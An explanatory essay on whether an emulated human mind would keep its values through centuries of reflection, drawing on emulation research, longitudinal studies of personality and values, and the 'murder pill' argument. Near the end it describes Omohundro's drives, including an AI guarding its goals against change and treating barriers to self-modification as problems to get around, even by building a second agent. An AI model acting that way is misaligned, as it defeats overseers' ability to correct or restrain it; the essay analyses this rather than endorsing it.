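# Would an emulated human mind keep its values through long reflection?

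## Brain emulation, reflection and what it means for values to be stable

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Writers also call it an upload or an em, and they call the biological person it is modelled on the original. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but the idea is used in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Several proposals in that field involve giving a hard question to an emulated person, or to an idealised version of one, letting that person think for centuries or longer, and then acting on the answer.

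Such a proposal depends on what happens to the person's values in the meantime. Nobody has ever thought for a thousand years, so we have to rely on evidence about ordinary lives and on arguments about minds that could live longer, think faster and alter themselves.

"Emulation" is a stronger term than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in reserving "emulation" for a model that produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. The report gives the example of a language model that has learned from one person's diary. It can write in the diarist's style and repeat her opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves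 out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Much the same should hold for values. A diary records some of the verdicts a person reached, but almost all the questions in a thousand years of reflection would be ones the diary didn't cover. To answer those as she would, the model needs whatever in her brain produced the verdicts.

### What an emulation could do that a person cannot

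On fast enough hardware, an emulation could think faster than a brain. At 1,000 times human speed, it would get through a subjective century of thought in about five weeks. If it asked a living friend a question and the friend took an hour to answer, the emulation would wait about 42 subjective days, so it would do most of its reflecting alone or with other emulations.

Whoever runs the program could also copy it. The copies would be the same person at the moment of copying and slightly different people from then on. The operator could instead save the emulation's state and later restart it from that point, with no memory of anything since. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on how long institutions could hold to one set of values, describes storing an emulation this way and consulting it about each new decision. With digital error correction, the stored copy would be extremely unlikely to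 change, even over millions of years.

A stored copy keeps its values because it does not think. Once somebody starts it, it learns, and the paper concedes that it is hard to be confident new experience would leave its values unchanged. Human beings seem to hold their values as a scattered mix of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, with no clear line between what they want and what they know. The proposed remedy is for the institution to start a fresh copy from the saved state for each high-stakes decision and tell it only what it needs to judge the case. For drift that is effectively random, the paper suggests asking many minds with slightly different backgrounds and taking the majority vote. That should work for random drift, but if a long period of thinking pushes every copy the same way, the vote will not correct the error.

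Someone with access to the program, including the emulated person, could also edit the mind directly by strengthening a connection, deleting a memory or dampening a fear. People already change themselves with drugs, schooling and habit, but slowly and imprecisely. An emulation might make a change in an afternoon and, with a saved copy, undo it the next day, if somebody still wanted to. Precision would still be a problem. If values are spread throughout the mind, there is no single place to edit them.

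### How far brain emulation has come

An emulation needs a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The largest so far is of a fruit fly, which Google Research announced on 3 September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*. The data, on Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* page, cover every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of a single male, about 166,000 according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Their survey found that the largest mouse sample mapped at this level of detail was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, and that projects under way aimed to map 2 to 3 percent of the mouse brain. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain, in which people had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

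A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how the cells behave electrically, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Philip Shiu and colleagues got round this in 2024 by giving every neuron in a fly model the same properties and scaling every connection by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The method is crude, but when they sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The startup Eon Systems has since claimed a complete fly emulation in a simulated body, and plans to emulate a mouse within two years. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed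 out that the brain model rests on the 2024 paper, and that the company had not released the new part, which links the model to the body. After the September map set off a craze for virtual flies that play video games, Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" and that getting a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

Models at human scale are bigger but less detailed. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The run covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of natural speed. According to Asimov Press, the team had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and cut the synapses to between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. Even this simplified model would have to run 120,000 times faster to reach the thousandfold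 speed of the thought experiments. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a newer project with a different aim. Its team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, which would make it a simulation in the sense above, but not of any particular person. The Asimov Press essay, whose writer spent a year on a 175-page report about brain emulation, predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

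### Reflection, drift and endorsed change

Reflection here means thinking about one's own values while being open to revising them. Long reflection is reflection that continues far beyond a human lifespan. It could be done by one mind or, in some proposals, by a whole society before it does anything irreversible.

Values are reflectively stable if their holder would keep them after examining them and gaining the power to change them. A man may keep the moral code he grew up with all his life, but if he has never questioned it, that reveals little about whether it is reflectively stable. A smoker who has examined his craving may also have it for decades, but it is not reflectively stable, because he would get rid of it if he could.

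*AGI and Lock-in* uses "stable" in a plainer sense, calling an institution very stable if it is very likely to last for a very long time. An institution could achieve that by forbidding reflection. In the paper's extreme case, an institution prevents all reasoning that might plausibly lead to drift, which would halt philosophy. Its values would last, but nobody would ever find out whether they were reflectively stable.

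Value drift is a change in values that the earlier self did not choose and would not approve of. A change is endorsed if the earlier self would approve of it, given an understanding of the change and its causes. Suppose a woman who has always eaten meat reads about slaughterhouses, thinks it over for a year and stops. The change is endorsed if her earlier self, shown the books and the reasoning, would agree that she was right to stop. Suppose she also takes a demanding job and gradually stops caring about an old friend. This is drift, because she did not choose it and her earlier self would be sorry to hear of it. Some changes are neither drift nor endorsed. For example, someone may choose an edit to her own mind, misjudge what it will do and become a person she would have dreaded, so that she chose the change but her earlier self would not approve of it.

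Endorsement depends on what the earlier self would think *if* it understood. Nobody can test this with living people, because the earlier self is gone. With an emulation, somebody could start the saved copy, explain what its successor has come to believe and why, and ask what it thinks. But there is no sharp line between explaining and persuading. For the similar problem of briefing a restored mind about a new situation, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting several copies, informing them in different ways, letting some of them advise on how to inform the others, and having them all discuss the answer. If the copies' answers still differ depending on who briefed them, the earlier self may have had no settled view.

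A faulty model could also change an emulated mind in ways unrelated to reasons or experience. A mind that reflects for centuries has to keep learning, so the program must reproduce how brain connections grow, weaken and disappear. An error too small to notice in a week's conversation could change a person's character over a thousand years. There is little biological data to check such a model against. Zanichelli and colleagues find that, in every animal they cover, recordings of brain activity are at least a hundred to a thousand times shorter than the animal's lifespan. Their survey does not address whether personality survives emulation.

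### Four separate questions

Discussions of whether an emulation "stays aligned" tend to run together four questions:

1. Does the mind keep the values it started with?
2. Would the person who started approve of the changes?
3. Are the final values good for everyone else?
4. Can anyone tell?

Almost any combination of answers is possible. A tyrant's emulation might keep its values perfectly for ten thousand years. The tyrant would have no changes to disapprove of, but the result would be terrible for everyone else. A slaveholder might come to find slavery abhorrent after a very long time spent thinking. He would have lost a value he started with, and other people would be much better off. His earlier self might not approve of the change, even given a full explanation. In that case the improvement counts as drift, which is a problem for anyone who uses "drift" to mean change for the worse.

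Loyalty to the original is therefore not enough to make an emulation safe for other people. We must also assume either that the original was decent to begin with or that reflection tends to lead to good values whoever does it. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, have some reason to believe the second. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that if some form of moral realism is true, institutions that take philosophy seriously might all converge on similar conduct from very different starting points. In that case, it would be worrying if an emulation reflected for a thousand years and didn't change any of its opinions.

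Observers may not be able to tell whether an emulation's values have changed, because a changed emulation still knows what the original would have said and can say it. The same paper mentions warning signs such as a later self that endorses options its less informed versions strongly reject, and unresolvable disagreements between minds with different experiences. But a mind that had learned something true and surprising about ethics would show the same signs.

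### A toy model

A little arithmetic shows how a value can be stable without being the value anyone started with. Let *v* stand for a person's leaning on one moral question, positive on one side and negative on the other, and let each round of reflection change it by the rule

*v*′ = *v* + 0.1(*v* − *v*³)

where *v*′ is the leaning after the round. When *v* is small, *v*³ is tiny, so the rule adds about a tenth of *v*: a faint leaning grows by 10 percent a round, as if the person kept finding reasons for what she was already inclined to think. As *v* approaches 1 the cubic term catches up, and at 1 the growth stops. The rule leaves a person alone at exactly −1, 0 or +1. Near −1 and +1, however, each round removes about a fifth of any small displacement, so the leaning returns. Near 0 each round adds a tenth to the displacement, and the leaning runs away.

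| Start | After 10 rounds | After 20 | After 30 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.32 | −0.67 | −0.99 |
| +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.67 | +0.99 |
| +0.90 | +0.99 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The people who start at −0.05 and +0.05 both still look nearly indifferent after ten rounds. After fifty, they have moved from their original values to near opposite ends of the scale, where more reflection will hardly change their views. The person who starts at +0.90 barely moves and finishes in almost the same place as the one who starts at +0.05, so an observer who sees only the final value can't tell whether its holder was committed all along or once nearly undecided. Someone at exactly 0 would stay there until the slightest disturbance sent her toward one end or the other. A long period without change is therefore weak evidence of stability if nothing has disturbed the mind during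 that time.

An emulation's starting point depends partly on the scan. If the scan reads *v* 0.1 too low, a person at +0.90 wakes at +0.80 and still ends up near +1. A person at +0.05 wakes at −0.05. An interview on the first day would be unlikely to reveal the difference, but she ends up near −1, while her original would have ended up near +1.

The model is an illustration, not a theory of minds. Nobody has measured *v*, and people hold many values at once. The rule also doesn't represent approval, so it cannot show whether the person at +0.05 would approve of herself at +1. The form of the rule is itself an assumption. Under the rule *v*′ = 0.9*v*, everyone converges to 0 wherever they begin, which roughly matches the view that all careful thinkers would eventually agree. No finding in neuroscience settles which rule is closer to the truth.

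### Why alignment researchers care

Nobody knows how to write down what people value in a form that would still be right if a very capable AI system took it literally. An emulation starts with the human values already in the brain, so nobody has to write them down. This appeals to people who favour indirect normativity, which means giving an AI its goal by pointing to a process that would work the goal out. Zanichelli and colleagues list an easier alignment problem among the motives for brain emulation research generally. The Asimov Press essayist took up the subject mainly to limit the dangers of advanced AI, but is now less certain that emulation would help, given how fast AI is developing.

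## Human lives: how values change over decades

The only direct evidence on how long values last comes from living people. Psychologists have compared the same people at intervals of up to 63 years, less than a tenth of the thousand years that some proposals would give an emulation. Most of the longest studies measured personality traits, such as conscientiousness, rather than values. The two are related, but people with very different values can be equally conscientious.

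### What the correlations measure

Most of these studies report rank-order stability, which is the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another. Researchers measure a trait in a group, measure it again years later and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept the same relative position, and 0 means the first scores don't help predict the second.

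Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla rate the importance of tradition at 2, 4 and 6 when they are 25, and at 3, 5 and 7 when they are 50. The correlation between their ratings at the two ages is exactly 1, although all three have become more traditional. Rank-order stability can therefore stay high while everyone's values shift together, so it can't show whether Anna's emulation would keep her values. Researchers also report mean-level change, the shift in the group's average, to detect this kind of movement.

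Questionnaires are also noisy, which makes people look less stable than they are. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite an average correlation of 0.75 between two tests of people's values six weeks apart, and few people can have rethought their values in that time. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes the same point about personality in Replication Index's *Personality over Time* (2021). An influential meta-analysis from 2000 put the average correlation at 0.55 after one year, 0.49 after ten and 0.25 after forty. If real change had lowered the correlation to 0.55 in one year, ten years at that pace would have left almost no correlation, so most of the initial drop must be measurement error. With the error removed, Schimmack estimates a correlation of about 0.98 from one year to the next, which matches James Conley's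 1984 estimate.

### From adolescence to old age

*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) is the longest study to use people's own answers at both the start and the end. It compared the personality scores of 1,795 Americans who took the Project Talent survey as high-school students in 1960 with their scores 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error, so differences at 16 accounted for roughly a tenth (0.31 squared) of the differences at 66. Average scores also changed by about half a standard deviation per trait, mostly towards what psychologists call maturity, with people becoming calmer and more conscientious. On a trait that rose by that amount, a typical 66-year-old scores higher than about 69 percent of the 16-year-olds did.

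*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) covered a longer interval and found even less continuity. In 1950 Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils, aged about 14, on six characteristics, including self-confidence, perseverance and stability of moods. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves on the same six and asked someone who knew them well to do the same. No characteristic showed a significant positive correlation between the two ages, and the highest correlation was 0.12. In a more complex model that allowed for differences in how people rate, the correlation for stability of moods was 0.26, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.50, and the correlation for conscientiousness, 0.22, narrowly missed significance.

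This is weak evidence that personality at 14 disappears by 77. Nate Hudson, a social psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the result could come from using different raters at the two ages, and that 174 people are too few to reveal a subtle correlation. The Scottish data support his first point, because participants' ratings of themselves at 77 correlated with their friends' and relatives' ratings at only 0.26 to 0.48. When agreement is that low between ratings made in the same year, a teacher's rating from 1950 would be unlikely to closely match a pensioner's self-rating from 2013, even if the pensioner's personality had not changed.

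Stability also depends heavily on age at the first test. In *Personality Stability and Change*, Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) combined 189 sets of longitudinal data on 178,503 people and concluded that differences between people settle during adolescence and young adulthood and are fairly stable among adults. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) found further evidence that stability rises into middle age and falls in later life. By that pattern, a person scanned at 50 would be more likely to remain stable than one scanned at 16, as long as her emulation kept behaving like a 50-year-old.

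### Studies of values

Values seem to last about as long as personality traits. In the 1930s the psychologist E. Lowell Kelly gave engaged couples a questionnaire on six kinds of value, and he tested them again 20 years later. Replication Index reports 20-year correlations ranging from 0.32 for social values to 0.60 for religious ones. After correcting for measurement error, Schimmack estimates the ten-year correlations at about 0.67 and 0.89. If those rates held for 50 years, the correlations would be about 0.14 and 0.55, so people's early religious values would still moderately predict their later ones, but their early social values would predict little. However, Kelly's sample was selective, and the Second World War took place between his two tests.

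Later studies mostly use the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist who sorted values into ten types and arranged them in a circle. Two pairs of opposites summarise the circle: conservation (security, conformity and tradition) versus openness to change, and self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature) versus self-enhancement (achievement and power). In Schwartz's original survey, people rate 57 values from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance").

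*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two German panels, one of which used a ten-item version of that survey. That panel's members were highly educated peace activists and sympathisers, who answered every three and a half years from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. Fewer than 200 people answered any two consecutive waves. Correlations between consecutive waves, uncorrected for measurement error, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The average rating of conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16. Openness to change started at 4.76, fell to 4.58 when the members were in their late thirties and returned to 4.76, so a study that tested them only in 1999 and 2017 would have found no change in average openness.

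The other panel, which represents the general population, supplied 7,833 people. They were about 21 on average in 1990 and 45 in 2016, although most answered for only part of that time. Among those without higher education, openness to change fell from 3.00 to 2.57 on a four-point scale, and conservation rose from 3.11 to 3.47. Both shifts are more than half a standard deviation. But this panel used an older questionnaire, in which the items for conservation were a happy partnership and having children. If people care more about having children at 45 than at 21, that is weak evidence of a change in their moral outlook.

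A Dutch panel avoids some of these problems. Smallenbroek and Stanciu followed 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019, although the average member answered only about three times. They found that people's values changed at every age, faster among the young, and that the relative importance of universalism (peace, freedom and equality) rose throughout adult life. So the old idea that values become fixed at about 25 is probably wrong. The changes are slow and go in similar directions for many people. The scores don't measure whether anyone approves of the changes, which matters for Wyeth's 2025 argument about an emulation and its original.

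### From decades to a thousand years

The simplest way to extend these findings is to assume a constant rate of change. If the correlation between a person's current and starting values falls by 2% each year, after *t* years it is 0.98 to the power *t*, which is 0.36 after 50 years and about two billionths after 1,000.

This model assumes that nothing about a person is permanent. If instead half of the variation between people comes from causes that never change, and the correlation for the other half is multiplied by 0.96 each year, then the overall correlation after *t* years is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96<sup>*t*</sup>. It is also 0.98 after one year, but it never drops below 0.5.

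| Years | No floor | Floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

No real study could tell these two columns apart over ten years. *Patterns of Continuity* (Fraley and Roberts, 2005) made the same point with published data on adults. The correlations averaged about 0.65, and they fitted both a curve that fell to zero and one that levelled off at about 0.55.

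Data from three or more dates allow a better test of whether the correlation has a floor. If it has none, the correlation across a long interval should equal the product of the correlations across its parts. Replication Index applies this test to a study of people at the start of college, at the end of college and at 40. The correlations across the two shorter intervals were 0.68 and 0.62, which multiply to 0.42, but the correlation across the whole period was 0.55. Something in these people seems to have persisted through both intervals. Fraley and Roberts found a similar pattern when they rearranged 3,218 correlations from 124 samples by age. For neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, the correlations with early childhood fell quickly and then stayed at about 0.20 to 0.30. Their table stops at age 30 and many cells are empty, but Damian and colleagues' uncorrected correlation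 of 0.23 over 50 years falls in the same range.

It is less clear how high the floor might be. *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) presented a model that separates stable from changing causes. It put the stable share of personality differences at over 50 percent, and at about 80 percent in the oldest group, with correlations reaching that level quickly. If so, correlations over 20 years should be no lower than correlations over ten. Schimmack later reported in *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (Replication Index, 2019) that they were lower in MIDUS, a long-running American survey, and concluded that the model had overestimated the stable share. Damian and colleagues' corrected figure of 0.31 also rules out a floor of 0.5 for the average trait measured from age 16. On balance, the data favour a low floor that correlations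 approach slowly, but the evidence is much better for personality than for values.

Even a well-established floor over a human lifetime might not last a thousand years. If some part of a person's outlook faded by a tenth of a percent a year, its correlation with the starting point would still be 0.95 after 50 years, and nobody using imperfect questionnaires could distinguish it from something permanent. The correlation would be 0.37 after 1,000 years and practically zero after 10,000. Researchers would need to follow people for centuries to detect such a slow change. Testing more people would not make up for short lives, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the first 60 years but no observations of later ones.

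If the correlation fell to zero, an emulation's original values would no longer predict its later ones, but the later ones could still be ordinary human values. In the no-floor model, people's rankings change while the overall spread of values stays the same. Someone who starts out unusually generous can expect to be about average after several centuries, and is as likely as anyone else to be unusually generous or unusually selfish. That would be a serious loss for an emulation chosen for its good character. The model also assumes that values stay within the ordinary human range, which is true of living people but may not hold for a mind running alone for a millennium.

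Mean-level change is also hard to extrapolate. Conservation values rose by about half a point in 18 years among the German activists. At that rate, their average would pass the top of the scale in roughly another 70 years. That is impossible, so the rise must slow before then, but the data do not show when.

### Ageing and circumstances

An emulation would not experience some of the causes of value change in living adults. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a report on a 12-year Dutch panel, lists three that Schwartz proposed: events such as wars and economic crises, the physical decline of ageing, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. An emulation need not grow frail, and if its operators keep it in a simulated room, it may never marry, raise a child or live through a recession. Without those causes, its values might change more slowly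 than a living person's.

An emulation's values might also change faster, because circumstances keep people's values steady as well as changing them. A doctor spends her days among colleagues who expect her to care about patients, and her friends would notice if she stopped. In studies of twins and other relatives, environment rather than genes accounted for most of the increase in personality stability from childhood to adulthood. An emulation that lost its job, family and friends on the day of the scan would lose some of what had kept its values steady. The figure of 0.98 a year comes from people whose circumstances had both effects, and no study shows what it would be without them.

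### Isolation, monotony and Dourado's argument

A winter at a polar station or a long stay in solitary confinement is probably the closest that living people come to an emulation's seclusion. Polar crews have company, but they live with the same few people, in the dark, with little to do outside their work. In their review *Psychological effects of polar expeditions* (2008), Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld describe poor sleep, slower thinking, low mood and quarrels, but also report that some people benefit from the experience and are glad they went.

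Solitary confinement appears to be worse, though studies of it disagree. The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian interviewed 14 isolated prisoners in Massachusetts, who were suing the prison at the time, and in 1983 described panic, trouble concentrating, extreme sensitivity to noise and, in some cases, hallucinations. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed Colorado prisoners for a year and reported in 2010 that those in segregation generally did not deteriorate more than the comparison groups, but critics have disputed this finding. All this research concerns mood and thinking, so it does not show whether isolation changes people's values. But a mind that can't concentrate or trust its senses can't reflect well on ethics, even if its values stay the same.

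In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Eli Dourado predicts that emulations would fare much worse than prisoners. He was replying to his former teacher Robin Hanson, an economist who thinks brain emulation is the most likely route to artificial intelligence. Dourado argues that human brains evolved for the life of Stone Age foragers and already cope badly with desks, processed food and a lack of sunlight, citing a figure of 15 percent for severe depression in developed countries. He thinks going from an office to life without a body would be a much greater change than going from foraging to an office, and concludes that emulations "will almost certainly go insane".

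Dourado anticipates the reply that operators could design an emulation's surroundings, giving it a simulated body, daylight, exercise, meals and friends. He suggests some of these measures himself but thinks they miss the point. He writes that for every factor designers remember to control, there may be thousands they have never considered. He also doubts that later attempts, if ethically permissible, would go much better than the first.

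His argument gives a good reason to expect trouble, but it does not show that madness is nearly certain. By his own figure, 85 percent of people in rich countries are not severely depressed, even though nobody designed modern life to suit a forager's brain. That suggests human minds tolerate a good deal of mismatch with their environment. The unknown factors matter only if their absence changes the signals that reach the brain. An emulation detailed enough to receive the same signals from a simulated walk as from a real one would not notice the difference. Nobody knows how accurate those signals would need to be.

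Designers could also learn from failures. If an emulation became paranoid within a month, they could stop it, return to the saved copy and try a different environment, though whether they should do this to a person at all is a separate question. This works only for problems that appear quickly and that someone can recognise. A simulated village might keep its inhabitant cheerful and sociable for decades while slowly making her indifferent to everyone outside it, and a month-long test would not detect that. The problem is especially serious for Christiano's 2012 proposal, which shuts one person in a simulated room with a computer.

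### Predicting one's own later values

People also seem to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some described how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than they predicted for the future. The typical 30-year-old, for example, predicted less change by 40 than the typical 40-year-old remembered since 30.

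The comparison relies on people's memories of how much they have changed, which may be inaccurate. The same gap would appear if people predicted the future accurately but exaggerated their past change, perhaps because they like to think they have improved. In *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022) found a larger gap in personality and life satisfaction among Americans than among Japanese. The Americans also took a more negative view of their own pasts, so memory probably accounts for some of the effect. The panel studies, which do not depend on memory, confirm that values go on changing through middle age. Anyone who expects to have finished changing is therefore likely to be wrong, even if the size of the illusion is uncertain.

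A person who agreed to be scanned because she trusted her values to last would be making this kind of forecast. Her mistake might be larger than usual, because she has watched other people grow old but has never seen anyone live for a thousand years. The emulation would face the same difficulty when deciding whether to restrain its later self. If it expected hardly any change, it would see little reason to take precautions.

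## The murder pill: whether an emulation that can edit itself would guard its values

Living people change mostly through causes they did not choose, such as ageing, work and the company they keep. An emulation that could edit its own program could also change its values deliberately. According to a well-known argument in AI alignment, it would be very reluctant to do so.

In a thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows what it does and refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and expects that some would if he took it. He might be delighted with the change afterward, but he makes the choice with the values he has now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, used an example like this in the 2000s to argue that an AI able to rewrite its own code wouldn't necessarily discard the goals its designers gave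 it, since being able to change a goal is not a reason to change it.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) generalized the idea. He described "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have unless their designers counteracted them, including drives to improve themselves and to clarify their goals. Goal preservation follows from how such an agent compares its options. When it considers an edit, it estimates how much of what it values now the world would contain with and without the change, and makes the edit only if the change would produce more. It would usually accept an edit that speeds up its thinking, since a faster mind gets more done, but would almost always reject one that replaces its goals, since the edited version would stop working toward the current ones. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009),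 his example was an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

Omohundro allowed for a few odd exceptions, such as an agent whose goal refers to the goal itself, or one that deletes part of a very long goal to save storage. The most realistic, which he credited to Carl Shulman, involves threats. An agent might make itself want revenge and let others see the change, because people hesitate to attack someone who will retaliate at any cost. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, extended the idea to cooperation, bargaining, promises and blackmail. The strategy works only if others can at least partly observe the agent's goals. An emulation might meet that condition by opening its program to inspection, although the inspectors would have to find its values in a network of model neurons.

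### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to an agent that has definite goals, foresees what an edit will do to them and controls its own editing. Gandhi meets these conditions by assumption, but an emulated person would meet them only partly.

Yudkowsky doesn't think people have definite goals of this kind. He and Nate Soares describe human goals as messy and path-dependent in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who drives to the same supermarket a hundred times, at first only for the groceries, may come to value the drive for itself and miss it after moving away. In standard decision theory, new information changes an agent's plans but never its ultimate goals, whereas people sometimes revise theirs after watching a film.

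People also have desires about their own desires. Suppose a man envies his successful sister, hates himself for it, and would gladly take a pill to remove the envy. He would be changing one desire to satisfy another, so his *U* has to include his opinion of his own motives. The argument then implies only that he will make whatever changes he currently approves of, not that he will keep his values. Those changes could be extensive, and they could depend on his mood. He may want to be rid of the envy at breakfast and of his affection for his sister at midnight, after a bad phone call. If he could act on either wish within minutes, he would need a compulsory waiting period.

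Omohundro would reply that a self-improving agent removes such conflicts, because inconsistent preferences waste its resources or let others take them. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so travels in circles without becoming better off. She can break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences, but each reversal makes a different city her favourite. If she comes to prefer Memphis to Chicago, for example, her favourite is Memphis. Consistency gives her no reason to choose one reversal over another. If a person's moral opinions contain circles like this, removing them changes her values, and two copies of her might do it differently.

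Gandhi also knows what the pill will do. An emulation could not be as sure about its edits, because changing one trait could affect others. Someone who turned down her fear of criticism might find that it had kept her honest. Surveys on the end-of-history illusion suggest that people predict their own minds poorly even without edits. An emulation could look up every connection in its own network and still not know what the connections meant. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that today's AI systems understand their own internal weights no better than people understand their neurons.

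Control can fail because the operators edit an emulation without its consent, or because of the emulation's own actions. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls an epilepsy patient whose implanted electrode happened to stimulate an erotic circuit, and who kept pressing the button until she was neglecting all her obligations. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe drug addiction as a spiral of self-modification, and expect that many more people would go wrong if they could edit their own brains. An addict may foresee where the drug is leading, dread it and take the drug anyway, which an agent that reliably maximised *U* would never do.

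The argument is still strong for the pill in the story. Almost any decent person would refuse an edit that she knew would make her enjoy murder, however confused her other values, because it conflicts with nearly everything she cares about. An emulation of a decent person is therefore unlikely to become a monster through a single edit whose effects it understands. A series of small edits is more dangerous, and so are edits whose effects it doesn't understand.

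### Many small pills

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, changed the story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be one of the most peaceful people alive and could give the money to charity, and then he gets the same offer again.

Suppose that Gandhi always accepts a loss of 1 percent when he considers one pill at a time, but that the original Gandhi would refuse to fall below 95 percent of his starting pacifism. If each pill removes 1 percent of what remains, five pills leave 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 95.1 percent, and six leave 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or 94.1 percent. The sixth pill crosses the original Gandhi's line, and the man who swallows it does so willingly. (Alexander simply subtracts one point per pill, which puts the line in the same place.)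 By then, Gandhi has a new line. If every version of him would tolerate losing 5 percent of its own pacifism, the line moves down with him:

| Pills taken | Pacifism left | Lowest level this version would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| 6 | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 77.7% |
| 69 | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 12.7% |

Each version of Gandhi stays above his own line and approves of the next version, yet after 459 pills he has less than 1 percent of his pacifism left, which would horrify the original Gandhi. Similarly, an emulation that asked only "Would I, as I am now, accept this edit?" could honestly answer yes every time and still end up with values that its original would have hated.

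The slide depends on Gandhi failing to look ahead. Suppose that there are exactly 100 pills, that every version of Gandhi knows this and can work out what later versions will do, and that each will accept ending up at most five pills beyond where he is. A Gandhi who has taken 95 will go on to 100. One who has taken 94 sees that one more pill would lead him to take all six that remain, so he stops. One who has taken 88 sees that one more would lead him to 94, which is also six away, so he stops too. The same reasoning gives a stopping point every six pills, down to 4. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills and collects $4 million.

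This works only because everyone can reason back from the last pill. An emulation with access to its own program would face no last edit, so its successive versions would need another limit that each could expect the rest to respect. Alexander suggests using a Schelling point, an arbitrary option that people settle on because it stands out, and turning it into a fence by committing to it in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doubted he would keep his oath, he could give his most valued possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth.

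### Binding the later self

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a commitment of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man asking for her consent as somebody else.

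The document limits what the older man can do with the land, but he can think whatever he likes. An emulation could likewise give someone else the only key to its editing tools, or a veto over any irreversible decision, and still read and argue without restriction. Its values might still change through thinking alone, but it could not act on the change by itself.

A commitment lasting centuries needs a guardian who doesn't change, but the nobleman's wife will grow older along with him. An early copy of the emulation could serve as the guardian, but if it never learned anything, it would soon struggle to understand its successor's requests. The successor might also find a way around the restriction. In his talk, Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve. Even a system that felt revulsion at changing its own code might build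 a second agent to run the altered computations.

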